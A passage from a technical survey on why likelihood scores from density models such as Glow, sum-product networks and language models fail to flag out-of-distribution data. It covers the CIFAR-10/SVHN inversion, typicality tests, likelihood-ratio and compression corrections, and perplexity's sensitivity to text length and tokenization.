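The table of bits per dimension allows a rough estimate of the terms. A model trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension to encode them, which is an upper limit on their entropy. If that model fitted well, the model trained on CIFAR-10 needed only about 0.33 bits per dimension more than the entropy of house numbers to encode them. It needed 3.464 bits for CIFAR-10 photographs, 1.41 more than the estimated entropy of house numbers. The advantage from low entropy was therefore about four times the penalty for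 being foreign.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that if the average is negative and the gap is large compared with the spread of the log-likelihoods, most foreign images must outscore most reference images. A negative average alone does not prove this.

### The same inversion in a small table

Suppose the columns of the reference data are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the columns of the foreign data are the same except that their variance is 0.25, and the model matches the reference distribution exactly. Apart from a constant, the model's log-likelihood for a record is minus half the sum of the record's squared values. The average squared value is 1 in the reference data and 0.25 in the foreign data, so each column lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.5 for a reference record and 0.125 for a foreign one. With d columns, the average log-likelihood of foreign records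 is therefore 0.375d nats (the unit of natural-log likelihood) higher than that of reference records.

The identity gives the same answer. Per column, KL(Q‖M) is 0.318, KL(P‖M) is zero and H(Q) − H(P) is −0.693.

| Columns | Average gap (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.375 | 0.30 |
| 10 | −3.75 | 0.02 |
| 3,072 | −1,152 | practically 0 |

Inversion can therefore happen even in a small table. It happened with a single column when the instrument stuck near 170 cm, and with ten columns the ranking is already almost completely reversed.

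CIFAR-10 and SVHN resemble this example. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, because the two collections have similar average pixel values but SVHN's house numbers vary less around them. The variances of the three colour channels, summed over the image, were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Using a rough approximation, they showed that this difference should produce an inversion in the constant-stretch version of Glow whatever its learned parameters are. They then moved the pixel values of images towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, and the likelihoods rose as predicted.

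### Why anomalies in tables seldom look like this

Likelihood fell below an AUROC of 0.5 on only one of the 47 benchmark tables, even though ten columns are enough for an almost complete inversion. This is probably because anomalies in tables seldom vary less than normal rows do.

Kim and colleagues derive a condition that helps to show why. For two Gaussian clouds with the same variance in every column, a perfect model's gap is negative if

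(distance between the means)² < d × (reference variance − foreign variance).

With the variances from the example and ten columns, the right-hand side is 7.5. If the foreign rows are also shifted by three standard deviations in a single column, the left-hand side is 9 and the gap becomes positive, because the shift in that column outweighs the low variance of all ten. With 3,072 columns the right-hand side is 2,304, so a shift confined to one column would have to exceed 48 standard deviations to make the gap positive.

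Many anomalies in tables have a value or combination of values far from the rest. This is consistent with Rozner and colleagues' finding that log-likelihoods usually vary more among anomalies than among normal rows. Screening such tables resembles applying a screen trained on house numbers to CIFAR-10 photographs, the direction in which likelihood works. This comparison is an inference, because nobody can accurately estimate the entropy and KL terms for real data, as Kim and colleagues note. Stuck sensors, default values and mass-produced copies are exceptions, since they can make anomalous rows less varied than normal ones.

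### Flows learn how pixels relate to their neighbours

Entropy explains why images of house numbers start with an advantage in likelihood, but not why a model trained on animals and vehicles penalises them so little for being foreign. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) looks for the reason in the flows' internal workings.

RealNVP and Glow consist of many coupling layers. Each layer divides the values of an image into two groups, keeps one group fixed and uses it to change the other:

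new value = (old value + t) × eˢ.

A neural network computes t and s from the fixed group. The log-likelihood includes the sum of all the s values, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies whatever remains after t is added, and the flow's final Gaussian gives large outputs low density. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only where −t accurately predicts the old value.

For example, suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, and the network predicts a value in a patch of plain wall with an error of 0.01. It can multiply that error by 50, which gives an output of 0.5 and adds log 50, or 3.9, to the log-likelihood. In a patch of fur the error might be 0.1. The network can then multiply it by only 5 to get the same output, which adds 1.6. The log-likelihood of a thousand values from plain wall would therefore be 2,300 higher than that of a thousand from fur, which is about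 the gap between images of house numbers and CIFAR-10.

In the usual design, the two groups of pixels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so the network can predict each pixel from its neighbours. The rule it learns (a pixel surrounded by black pixels is probably black) works on almost any picture. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small flow on images of clothing, and its networks predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits as well as those of clothing. They could still see the edges of the original image in the flow's final output, which also suggests that the flow was recording appearance and not what the picture showed.

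The researchers then kept the layers from relying on neighbouring pixels by having each layer predict one half of the image from the other, top from bottom or bottom from top. The first layer predicted badly, but the second and third were almost perfect, even on digits, although the bottom half of an unfamiliar digit isn't enough to work out the top. They could do this because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it.

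To block this route, they used a pattern in which information has to pass through three layers before it can return to the same part of the image. Flows trained on clothing then gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. Narrowing the networks so that they could not simply copy their inputs had a similar effect, lowering the likelihood of digits without changing that of clothing. Both results support the explanation. Narrowing did not fully solve the problem, however, because flows trained on celebrity faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

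Fitting the training data better would not necessarily solve the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that densities that score equally well on the training data can assign arbitrarily different likelihoods to foreign images, as Zhang and colleagues' example with a million records suggested. The density a flow approximates depends on its architecture and training procedure, and coupling layers favour one that is high for all images with smooth local structure.

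### How much does the number of columns matter?

Kim and colleagues support their explanation for the rarity of inversion in tables, fewer and less correlated columns, with a theorem and several experiments.

The theorem about the number of columns assumes a perfect model, reference columns that are independent of each other, and a gap that is already negative. Under these assumptions, it gives a lower bound on the gap that falls in proportion to the number of columns. This bound limits how bad the inversion can become, but it does not show that the inversion becomes that bad.

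Under the stronger condition that every column would be inverted on its own, the gap itself must fall at least in proportion to d, the number of columns. With a further condition on the spread of the log-likelihoods, the highest possible AUROC shrinks towards zero as d grows. For the Gaussian example, this gives a ceiling of about 3.8/d, which is 0.38 for ten columns and 0.001 for 3,072. Adding columns therefore worsens an existing inversion but does not create one.

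Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so the theorem does not apply to raw images. A second version allows columns to depend on each other within blocks, but the blocks must still be independent. For their main experiment, the researchers therefore used independent component analysis, which re-expresses each image as a list of roughly independent numbers. They kept between 1,024 and 30 of these components and fitted a RealNVP flow each time. (CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has more categories.)

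| Reference / foreign | AUROC, 1,024 components | AUROC, 30 components |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The inversions became milder with fewer components, as the theory suggests. But all six results moved towards 0.5, which could also happen because discarding components removes information that separates the two collections. Likelihood still ranked house numbers the wrong way round in all three cases with thirty columns, an ordinary number for a table, so a small number of columns cannot be what protects tables from inversions.

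High dimensionality doesn't always hurt detection, either. The widest table in the benchmark collection, InternetAds, has 1,555 columns, and the flow's AUROC on it was 0.875. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced each image with an embedding of 1,792 numbers, still more than half of the original 3,072, and a flow trained on the CIFAR-10 embeddings distinguished them from SVHN embeddings with an AUROC of 0.73. Changing what the numbers represented helped more than Kim and colleagues' reduction to 30 components.

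Kim and colleagues measured how strongly the columns are related using intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. A two-column table has an intrinsic dimension of 1 if one column is an exact function of the other. The researchers estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each record and its nearest neighbours, then divided the estimate by the number of columns.

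| Data | Intrinsic dimension as a share of columns |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3% |
| SVHN | 0.2% |
| landsat (table) | 39% |
| satellite (table) | 42% |
| magicgamma (table) | 70% |
| waveform (table) | 81% |

The large contrast fits the account of coupling layers, since pixels that vary in so few directions are easy to predict from each other. The link to detection is less certain. Of the 28 tables on which the flow did not place first or second, 82% had a share below one half, but this means little without the same figure for the other 19 tables. The benchmark's CIFAR-10 embeddings also weaken the case that a low share causes poor detection. They vary in about 23 of 512 directions, a share of only 4.5%, yet the flow detected anomalies among them with an AUROC of 0.95.

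### Sum-product networks on digits

Most of this evidence comes from flows. ABDA is a sum-product network, and early results suggested that this family might be safer on images.

In *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018) gave their networks a random structure instead of learning it from the data. They trained one on MNIST digits with an objective that combined likelihood with correct classification. They then computed log-likelihoods for MNIST test digits, house numbers converted to small grey images, and handwritten digits from another collection, SEMEION. In histograms, the log-likelihoods of the two foreign sets were clearly separated from those of the MNIST digits.

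The network also gave low likelihoods to strange images within MNIST itself. The researchers displayed some of the test digits with the lowest likelihoods. These looked peculiar, and the researchers could not read two of them. This is close to what someone screening a training set would want.

These results do not show that sum-product networks avoid inversion. Peharz and colleagues reported histograms but no AUROC, and tested only the easy direction, with plain digits as the reference and busier photographs as the foreign data. Flows pass similar tests. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) lists MNIST as reference and clothing as foreign among the unproblematic pairs, but likelihood alone still gives extremely low AUROCs when the reference images have higher entropy than the foreign ones.

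The researchers also fixed the variance of every Gaussian in the network at 1, because learning the variances gave worse results. Narrowing the Gaussian for a predictable pixel raises that pixel's likelihood, which is one reason flows assign higher likelihood to smooth images. A network with fixed variances cannot do this, but ABDA learns its variances, so it could.

Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, challenged the belief that probabilistic circuits, the wider family that includes sum-product networks, recognise unfamiliar data. They trained a circuit to classify house numbers and flagged images when its class probabilities were spread out. A threshold that kept 95% of the house numbers caught only 24% of the images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. This is a serious failure of the classifier's uncertainty, but the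 test did not measure likelihood, which might have done better in this direction, with house numbers as the training data and scenes as the foreign images.

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how well likelihood detects foreign images. The researchers reduced MNIST digits to 7 × 7 black-or-white pixels, trained a probabilistic circuit on one digit at a time and treated the other digits as foreign. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary digits (it flagged 8%), likelihood caught 50% of single foreign digits. When the researchers scored digits in batches of ten, it caught 90.5% of foreign batches.

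The same test was much harder on five tables, where one class of rows served as the reference and another as foreign. Likelihood caught 9% of single foreign rows while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. This result does not contradict the better figures for rare anomalies, because classes within a table can overlap heavily. But it shows that a single row may provide little evidence of whether it is foreign.

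A 7 × 7 image has only 49 columns of data, one per pixel. At the full 28 × 28, the circuit fitted the digits less faithfully, and false alarms rose. The researchers' own score, which combines likelihoods from many nodes of the circuit, wrongly flagged 18% of ordinary batches of a thousand digits at 7 × 7 and 82% at 28 × 28. None of the three studies settles the hard case, in which a sum-product network is trained on varied photographs and then given simpler ones. The entropy identity holds for any density model, so ABDA has no general protection in that case.

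### Which tabular assumptions fail on pixels

A density model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigns higher density to house numbers and blank images than to its own training photographs, so the assumption that anomalies have low density fails.

It is also doubtful that the model estimates density well enough to rank images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may partly explain why foreign images get high likelihood, as Zhang and colleagues argued.

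Kim and colleagues produced a failure that entropy cannot explain. They trained flows on one artificial Gaussian and tested them on another with the same spread but a different mean. A perfect model would have a positive gap, but in most of their settings the AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the number of columns grew into the thousands. The problem disappeared when they changed the activation function, a basic component of the flow's neural networks.

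The assumption about columns also fails, though less obviously. Together, the pixels contain everything a person needs to recognise a house number, but a single pixel means little by itself, unlike an age or an employment status. In the earlier wide table, irrelevant columns hid an anomaly by adding random noise. The thousands of easily predicted pixels in an image are a worse problem because they raise the score of every smooth picture, whatever it shows.

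## Can a corrected likelihood score detect foreign images?

Glow gives images of house numbers, which are foreign to it, much higher scores than animal photographs, when it should give them lower ones. Because the scores differ so much, researchers have tried to keep the fitted model and change how the screen uses its log-likelihood. One approach is to flag scores that are too high as well as those that are too low.

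### Dense regions that hold almost no samples

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. In a standard Gaussian with that many dimensions, a sample's log-density is lower than the centre's by half its squared distance from the centre. That squared distance averages 3,072, so the log-density at the centre is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample. Yet nearly all samples lie between 53.3 and 57.5 units from the centre.

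The reason is that probability is density multiplied by volume, and in so many dimensions hardly any volume is near the centre. At half the usual distance from the centre, the density is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher, but a ball of that radius has about 10⁹²⁵ times less volume than one that reaches the usual distance.

Nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian fall in a thin shell, its typical set, which excludes the points of highest density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that image models behave similarly. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates pictures that look like house numbers, even though it assigns high likelihoods to real pictures of them.

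Their test asks whether a batch of M images has a normal average score. It flags the batch if

| (average of −log p(x) over the batch) − H | > ε.

H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images. To set ε, the researchers drew 50 batches of M images from held-out reference data, computed the left-hand side for each, and took the 99th percentile.

In theory, H should be the model's own entropy, which one can estimate from images the model generates, but this version of the test did worse. With Glow trained on clothing, it flagged none of the batches of 25 pictures of letters, while the version based on training images flagged all of them. In practice, the test therefore checks whether new images score like the training images, which is not quite the same as checking whether they belong to the model's typical set.

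### Why the test needs batches

Averaging scores over a batch makes a small shift easier to detect. Suppose foreign images score one standard deviation higher than reference images on average, with the same spread. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test would flag about 6% of single foreign images, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 25. Glow's results follow this pattern, with false alarms on at most 2% of reference batches.

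| Glow trained on | Foreign images | Batches of 2 flagged | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Batches help only if their images come from the same source. A user could test a delivery of images from a new supplier this way, but one foreign image among 24 ordinary ones would barely change the average.

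The test also assumes that foreign images have a different average log-likelihood from reference images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the test accounts for the entropy of the reference data but not of the foreign data, whose low entropy can raise the average log-likelihood by as much as their poor fit lowers it. In the earlier example with Gaussian columns, moving the foreign mean from 0 to 0.87 would raise the average squared value to 1, the same as in the reference data, so even an infinitely large batch would pass.

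Similarly, when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on real images of celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had almost the same distribution of log-likelihoods as the faces, so no threshold could separate the two. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection. Results also depended on the model. With a variational autoencoder trained on clothing images, the test flagged 99% of pairs of letter images, but with PixelCNN trained on clothing images, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25.

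### Single images and table rows

For a single image, the test reduces to the distance between its log-likelihood and the average. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tried this with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. It had an AUROC of 0.845 on house numbers, against 0.083 for plain likelihood, but only 0.576 on CIFAR-100 and 0.458 on faces. (Their comparison of methods lists 0.42 for typicality on house numbers among the AUROCs. That figure is the share of pairs flagged in the table above, so it makes the test look worse than it is.)

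On tabular data, the test does worse on average than plain likelihood. Kim and colleagues applied it to the same flow and the same 47 tables, and the average AUROC fell from 0.858 with plain likelihood to 0.818. The test ranked ninth or lower among the detectors on 30% of the tables, compared with 6% for likelihood. On almost every table the result changed little or got worse. The main exception was yeast, the one table where likelihood had been inverted.

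The two-cluster table of ages and employment shows why. The average log-likelihood there is about −4.3. A 40-year-old employee has a log-likelihood of −3.6 and a 24-year-old employee has one of −4.9. Both are about equally far from the average, so the test rates them as about equally unusual. When anomalies lie where density is low, flagging the densest rows only adds false alarms.

### Comparing with a background model

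A second kind of correction asks how much better the model explains an image than some more general model does. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an image as a background plus the content that matters. In pictures of clothing and digits the background is black, and they found a correlation of 0.85 between the share of black pixels and the log-likelihood. Their score is

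log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p is the ordinary model and p₀ is a background model. Low values suggest foreign data.

The background model is a second copy of the network, trained on damaged versions of the training images. Each pixel has a fixed chance, usually between 10% and 20%, of being replaced with a random value, which destroys the shapes but keeps the general statistics. If both networks model the background equally well, its contribution cancels out and only the content affects the corrected score.

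With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The researchers chose the damage rate using a third collection of foreign images, which were letters in the first case and grey versions of CIFAR-10 in the second. A user therefore needs some foreign examples, real or simulated, but these need not be the kind that will turn up later.

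Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain why such ratios can work. Averaged over foreign data Q, with M the ordinary model and R the background model, the score is

KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖M).

The corrected score no longer depends on the entropy of the foreign data, which caused the inversion, but it still depends on how well the background model happens to fit that data. Suppose reference images score 200 on average, and the ordinary model's divergence from some foreign images is 700 nats. If the background model's divergence from them is 600, they score 600 − 700 = −100 and stand out. If it is 1,000, they score 300 and look more normal than the reference images. The method therefore relies on an unstated assumption that the background model fits any incoming images reasonably well.

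Ren and colleagues also built a harder and more realistic test from bacterial DNA. The reference data were fragments from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, and the foreign data came from classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626, partly because it depended heavily on how often the letters G and C appeared in a fragment. The ratio reached 0.755, ahead of an ensemble of 20 classifiers at 0.695. This gain is useful, but the ratio separated the bacteria far less well than it separated clothing from digits, where it was nearly perfect.

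### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor in place of a background model. They started from the high likelihood of simple images, which they tested by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks. Its likelihood under Glow rose at every step. Across a dozen image collections, the correlation between an image's compressed size and its log-likelihood was about −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x):

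S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits per dimension. High values suggest foreign data. Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits per value for a photograph of a dog and the compressor needs 5.5, which gives S = −2.0. For a house number the model needs only 2.4 bits, but the compressor needs just 3.2, so S is −0.8. The house number now looks more foreign, because the model's advantage over the compressor is smaller.

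This score is also a likelihood ratio, since a compressor that encodes an image in L bits in total implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. The score requires no extra training, and its only setting is the choice of compressor. The table shows AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with the modern compressor FLIF.

| Foreign images | Likelihood | Corrected for size |
|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
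| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10, held out | 0.564 | 0.618 |

The researchers compared foreign images with the training images, and even CIFAR-10 photographs that the model had not been trained on scored 0.618 (last row). Some of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 therefore probably reflects overfitting rather than a difference in subject.

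The result can depend on the choice of compressor. When separating clothing images from digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, but JPEG2000 was the best of the three at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers. Serrà and colleagues expect better compressors to give more reliable scores, but a user without labelled foreign images has no sure way to pick one. The method assumes that a general-purpose compressor compresses foreign images well relative to the trained model.

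### Several statistics at once

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the idea of typicality to several statistics of a trained model. Its detector computes these numbers for each training image and fits a second, simple density estimator to them:

score(x) = log q(t₁(x), t₂(x), …, tₖ(x)).

Here t₁ might be the log-likelihood. An image is suspicious if its combination of values was rare in training, whether those values are high or low. This amounts to an ordinary density screen on a small table with one row per image and one column per statistic. It needs no labels or foreign examples, and it works with an already trained model. But it can detect only foreign images that differ in the chosen statistics, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem say the choice of statistics can seem arbitrary.

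Kamkari and colleagues, in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), combine likelihood with one particular statistic, the local intrinsic dimension, which is the intrinsic dimension of the model's distribution around a single image. A flat-coloured image can vary in only three ways and still be a flat colour, while a photograph can vary in many more. Their rule accepts an image only if

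log p(x) ≥ a and local dimension(x) ≥ b.

An image with a high likelihood and a low local dimension lies on a tall but very thin peak of the density, which contains little probability. The second threshold flags such images. The rule assumes that foreign images with high likelihood are simpler than the reference images, so it would miss foreign images that match the reference data in both likelihood and local dimension.

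### The corrections compared on one flow

Each method looks good in the study that introduced it, partly because those studies concentrate on pairs of image collections where the foreign images get the higher likelihood. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, by Kim and Yoon, who also worked on the study of 47 tables, tests several corrections on the same kind of flow, ResFlow, for ten pairs. The joint score in the table is a Gaussian mixture fitted to the log-likelihood of the flow's output and the compressed size. The means over all ten pairs are calculated from the published figures.

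| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | Mean of ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.979 | 0.61 |
| Background ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.087 | 0.69 |
| Compressed size | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.341 | 0.77 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.608 | 0.969 | 0.84 |
| Joint score | 0.892 | 0.405 | 0.685 | 0.992 | 0.86 |

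All four corrections detect house numbers, but all four fall below 0.5 on some other pair where plain likelihood did not. The last pair shows how a correction can hurt. Clothing is more complex than digits, so a model trained on digits rightly gives it low likelihood. But clothing also compresses badly, so subtracting its large file size removes the signal that marked it as foreign.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages two of the methods. Kim and Yoon used PNG, the weaker compressor in several of Serrà and colleagues' tests, and a fixed damage rate of 20% for every background model. But a user with no foreign examples would have to make similar choices without being able to test them, so the results may be a fair guide to what such a user could expect.

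### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon's own method changes the image before the flow scores it. In a preliminary test, they added faint random noise to house numbers only. Noise with a standard deviation of about a hundredth of the colour range was enough to bring the AUROC close to 1. A real screen can't do this because it doesn't know which images are foreign, so they let the amount of noise depend on how unfamiliar an image looks:

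standard deviation of the noise = 0.4 × (1 − λ).

λ is the highest cosine similarity between the new image's embedding and those of the training images. The embeddings come from a network trained on ImageNet. An image with λ = 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, and one with λ = 0.60 gets noise of 0.16, which lowers its likelihood far more.

This method averaged an AUROC of 0.98 over the ten pairs and never fell below 0.92. But λ alone, without a density model, did as well or better on nine of the pairs and averaged 0.99. The results also hardly changed when Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, so the flow was mostly converting a similarity score into a likelihood. They do not claim to beat similarity alone, and they present the experiment mainly as evidence that likelihood follows entropy more than content.

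They do report a case where the flow helps. When they replaced λ with random numbers that separated foreign from reference images only moderately (AUROC 0.76), the combined method reached between 0.78 and 0.82. But all three pairs in this test had house numbers as the reference, and plain likelihood had already scored above 0.99 on those pairs, so adding the noise lowered the score.

### Detectors without a density

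Several signals, including similarity to training images, need no density model. Serrà and colleagues compared their own score with results they collected from other studies. A method that measures the distance from an image's features to the centre of each known class had an AUROC of 0.991 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, compared with 0.950 for their score. On CIFAR-100, a method that trains a classifier on a separate collection of outliers reached 0.933, compared with 0.736 for their score.

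These competing methods use more information. The first needs class labels and the second needs examples of outliers, while the embeddings in Kim and Yoon's study come from a network trained on a large labelled collection of photographs. In distinguishing images of clothing from images of digits, where labels help less, Ren and colleagues' ratio scored 0.994 and the class-centre method scored 0.942.

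Embedding similarity also detects some kinds of foreign images poorly. With ordinary digits as the reference, similarity alone detected digits blurred by fog almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.62 for rotated digits and 0.71 for shifted ones. Adding the flow did not help with either. This kind of detector depends on the network's features changing when an image becomes foreign in the way the user cares about.

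### Diffusion models of representations

Some recent detectors keep the plain likelihood but change what it measures. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Järve and colleagues, and *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) both use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data by gradually removing the noise. In the second paper, a pretrained encoder turns each image into a vector z, and the researchers train the diffusion model only on the vectors of reference images.

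The trained model defines a smooth path that carries any vector z₀ to a point z_T in a simple noise distribution. If v is the velocity along the path, the log-likelihood is

log p(z₀) = log p(z_T) + ∫ div v(z_t, t) dt.

The integral, which is estimated numerically, has the same role as the stretch term in a normalizing flow. The formula has no background model, compressor or second threshold, and low values again indicate unusual inputs. It also has no protection against low-entropy foreign data, so the method depends on an encoder that places foreign images where reference images are rare instead of packing them into a dense part of the reference data.

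## What does likelihood measure when the data is text?

A language model already gives any text a probability, so it can serve as a screen without an encoder or a separate density model. It reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these predictions:

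p(text) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

For the words "The patient slept", the predictions might be as follows.

| Token | Probability given the earlier tokens | Log |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | −3.0 |
| patient | 0.002 | −6.2 |
| slept | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| Whole text | 0.000001 | −13.8 |

The result is a true probability and not a density, so nobody can reorder texts by stretching a scale, as happened with incomes.

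TabPFN scores the rows of a table with the same chain of predictions, but positions in a text don't have fixed meanings as columns do. The second column of the age-and-status table always holds employment status, while the second token of a text can be a noun, a verb or half a name. Adding a token at the start also shifts every later token by one place, and texts range from a few tokens to many thousands. Raw text therefore has no columns for ABDA to model.

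### Why short texts score high

Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so log-likelihood falls as a text gets longer. Suppose the reference texts have 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, and a foreign text has 20 tokens with an average of −5. The foreign tokens are on average about seven times less probable than the reference tokens, yet the foreign text has the higher log-likelihood, −100 compared with −900.

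Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an openly available language model. Their reference data were posts from internet discussion groups (20 Newsgroups), and the foreign data were much shorter sentences from film reviews (SST-2). Log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, a more complete inversion than Glow's on house numbers. The entropy explanation for images also applies here, because short texts have less room to vary than long ones.

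The usual remedy is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

perplexity = exp(−log p(text) / number of tokens).

"The patient slept" has a perplexity of 100, as if the model had chosen each token from 100 equally likely ones. Perplexity is based on the average log-likelihood per token, and this averaging can make a large difference when texts vary in length. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) trained a small model, GPT-2, on paragraph-long film reviews and tested it on the short SST-2 sentences. The AUROC was close to 0 with total log-likelihood and 0.969 with perplexity.

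A gentler correction removes only the usual effect of length. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) reports that in a model of proteins, which are sequences of amino acids, log-likelihood fell by about 1.96 for each additional position. The researchers added that amount back for each position, but noted that length explained only about 75% of the variation in scores.

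### What averaging hides

An average can hide a short strange passage in a long ordinary text. If 290 tokens have an average log-probability of −3 and ten have an average of −9, the text's perplexity is 24.5, compared with 20.1 without the strange passage. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the usual design of language model. If such a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts incorrectly but gives very low perplexity.

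The average log-probability per token is also noisier for short texts than for long ones. Suppose the log-probabilities of ordinary tokens are independent, with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 3, and the screen flags any text that averages below −3.5. If the averages follow a bell curve, the screen wrongly flags about 30% of ordinary ten-token texts but only 0.2% of ordinary 300-token texts.

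Context adds to this difference because the model has more text from which to predict later tokens. In texts written by language models, *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. A single perplexity threshold for all lengths would therefore tend to flag short texts too often. A user can instead compare each text with reference texts of similar length.

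### How tokenization changes the score

Perplexity also depends on how the model's tokenizer divides words into tokens. Suppose a model gives "rhododendron" a log-probability of −8.3. If the word is one token, its average log-probability per token is −8.3. If the tokenizer splits it into four, the first token might score −8 and the other three −0.1 each, because the first makes the rest easy to predict. The total is the same, but the average is about −2.1, which looks unremarkable.

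*LBR* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products, calls such nearly certain pieces "ghost tokens" and notes that they inflate averaged scores. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a case where "himself" was two tokens while the other reflexive pronouns were one each. It concludes that averaging replaces a bias towards short texts with one that depends on tokenization.

Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers often divide by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text:

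bits per byte = −log p(text) / (number of bytes × ln 2).

Suppose two models each give a 60-byte sentence a log-likelihood of −36 nats, but one divides it into 12 tokens and the other into 20. Their perplexities are 20 and 6, but both score 0.87 bits per byte.

Measuring by bytes creates a new problem when comparing languages. An English letter takes one byte in the standard encoding, whereas a letter in the Devanagari script, used for Hindi and Nepali, takes three. If a Hindi translation of the sentence also had a log-likelihood of −36 but took up 120 bytes, it would score 0.43 bits per byte and look twice as predictable as the original. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) identifies this bias. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) found that bits per byte also favours one method of tokenization over another, even in untrained models.

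A tokenizer can also affect how well the model learns a language. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compared two models with 268 million parameters, one trained with a faulty rule for splitting text and the other with the corrected rule. With equal training compute, the correction lowered the score on the same unseen Nepali text from 0.4080 to 0.3899 bits per byte.

A screen that uses a single model does not have to compare tokenizers, but it still needs a separate threshold for each input language. Otherwise, it may flag text because its language was rare in the training data, or pass strange text because the tokenizer splits its script into many predictable pieces.

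### Repetition looks normal and names look strange

Even a perfect model gives low probability to information that the earlier text does not determine. Ten random digits in a telephone number lower the log-likelihood by about 23 nats, because each digit has a probability of one in ten. A surname chosen uniformly from 10,000 lowers it by about 9.2. Code mixes predictable syntax with arbitrary names and version numbers, so its score depends on the proportion of each, as well as on how much code the model has seen. Original prose also scores low, because a fresh image or an unexpected turn of phrase is hard to predict.

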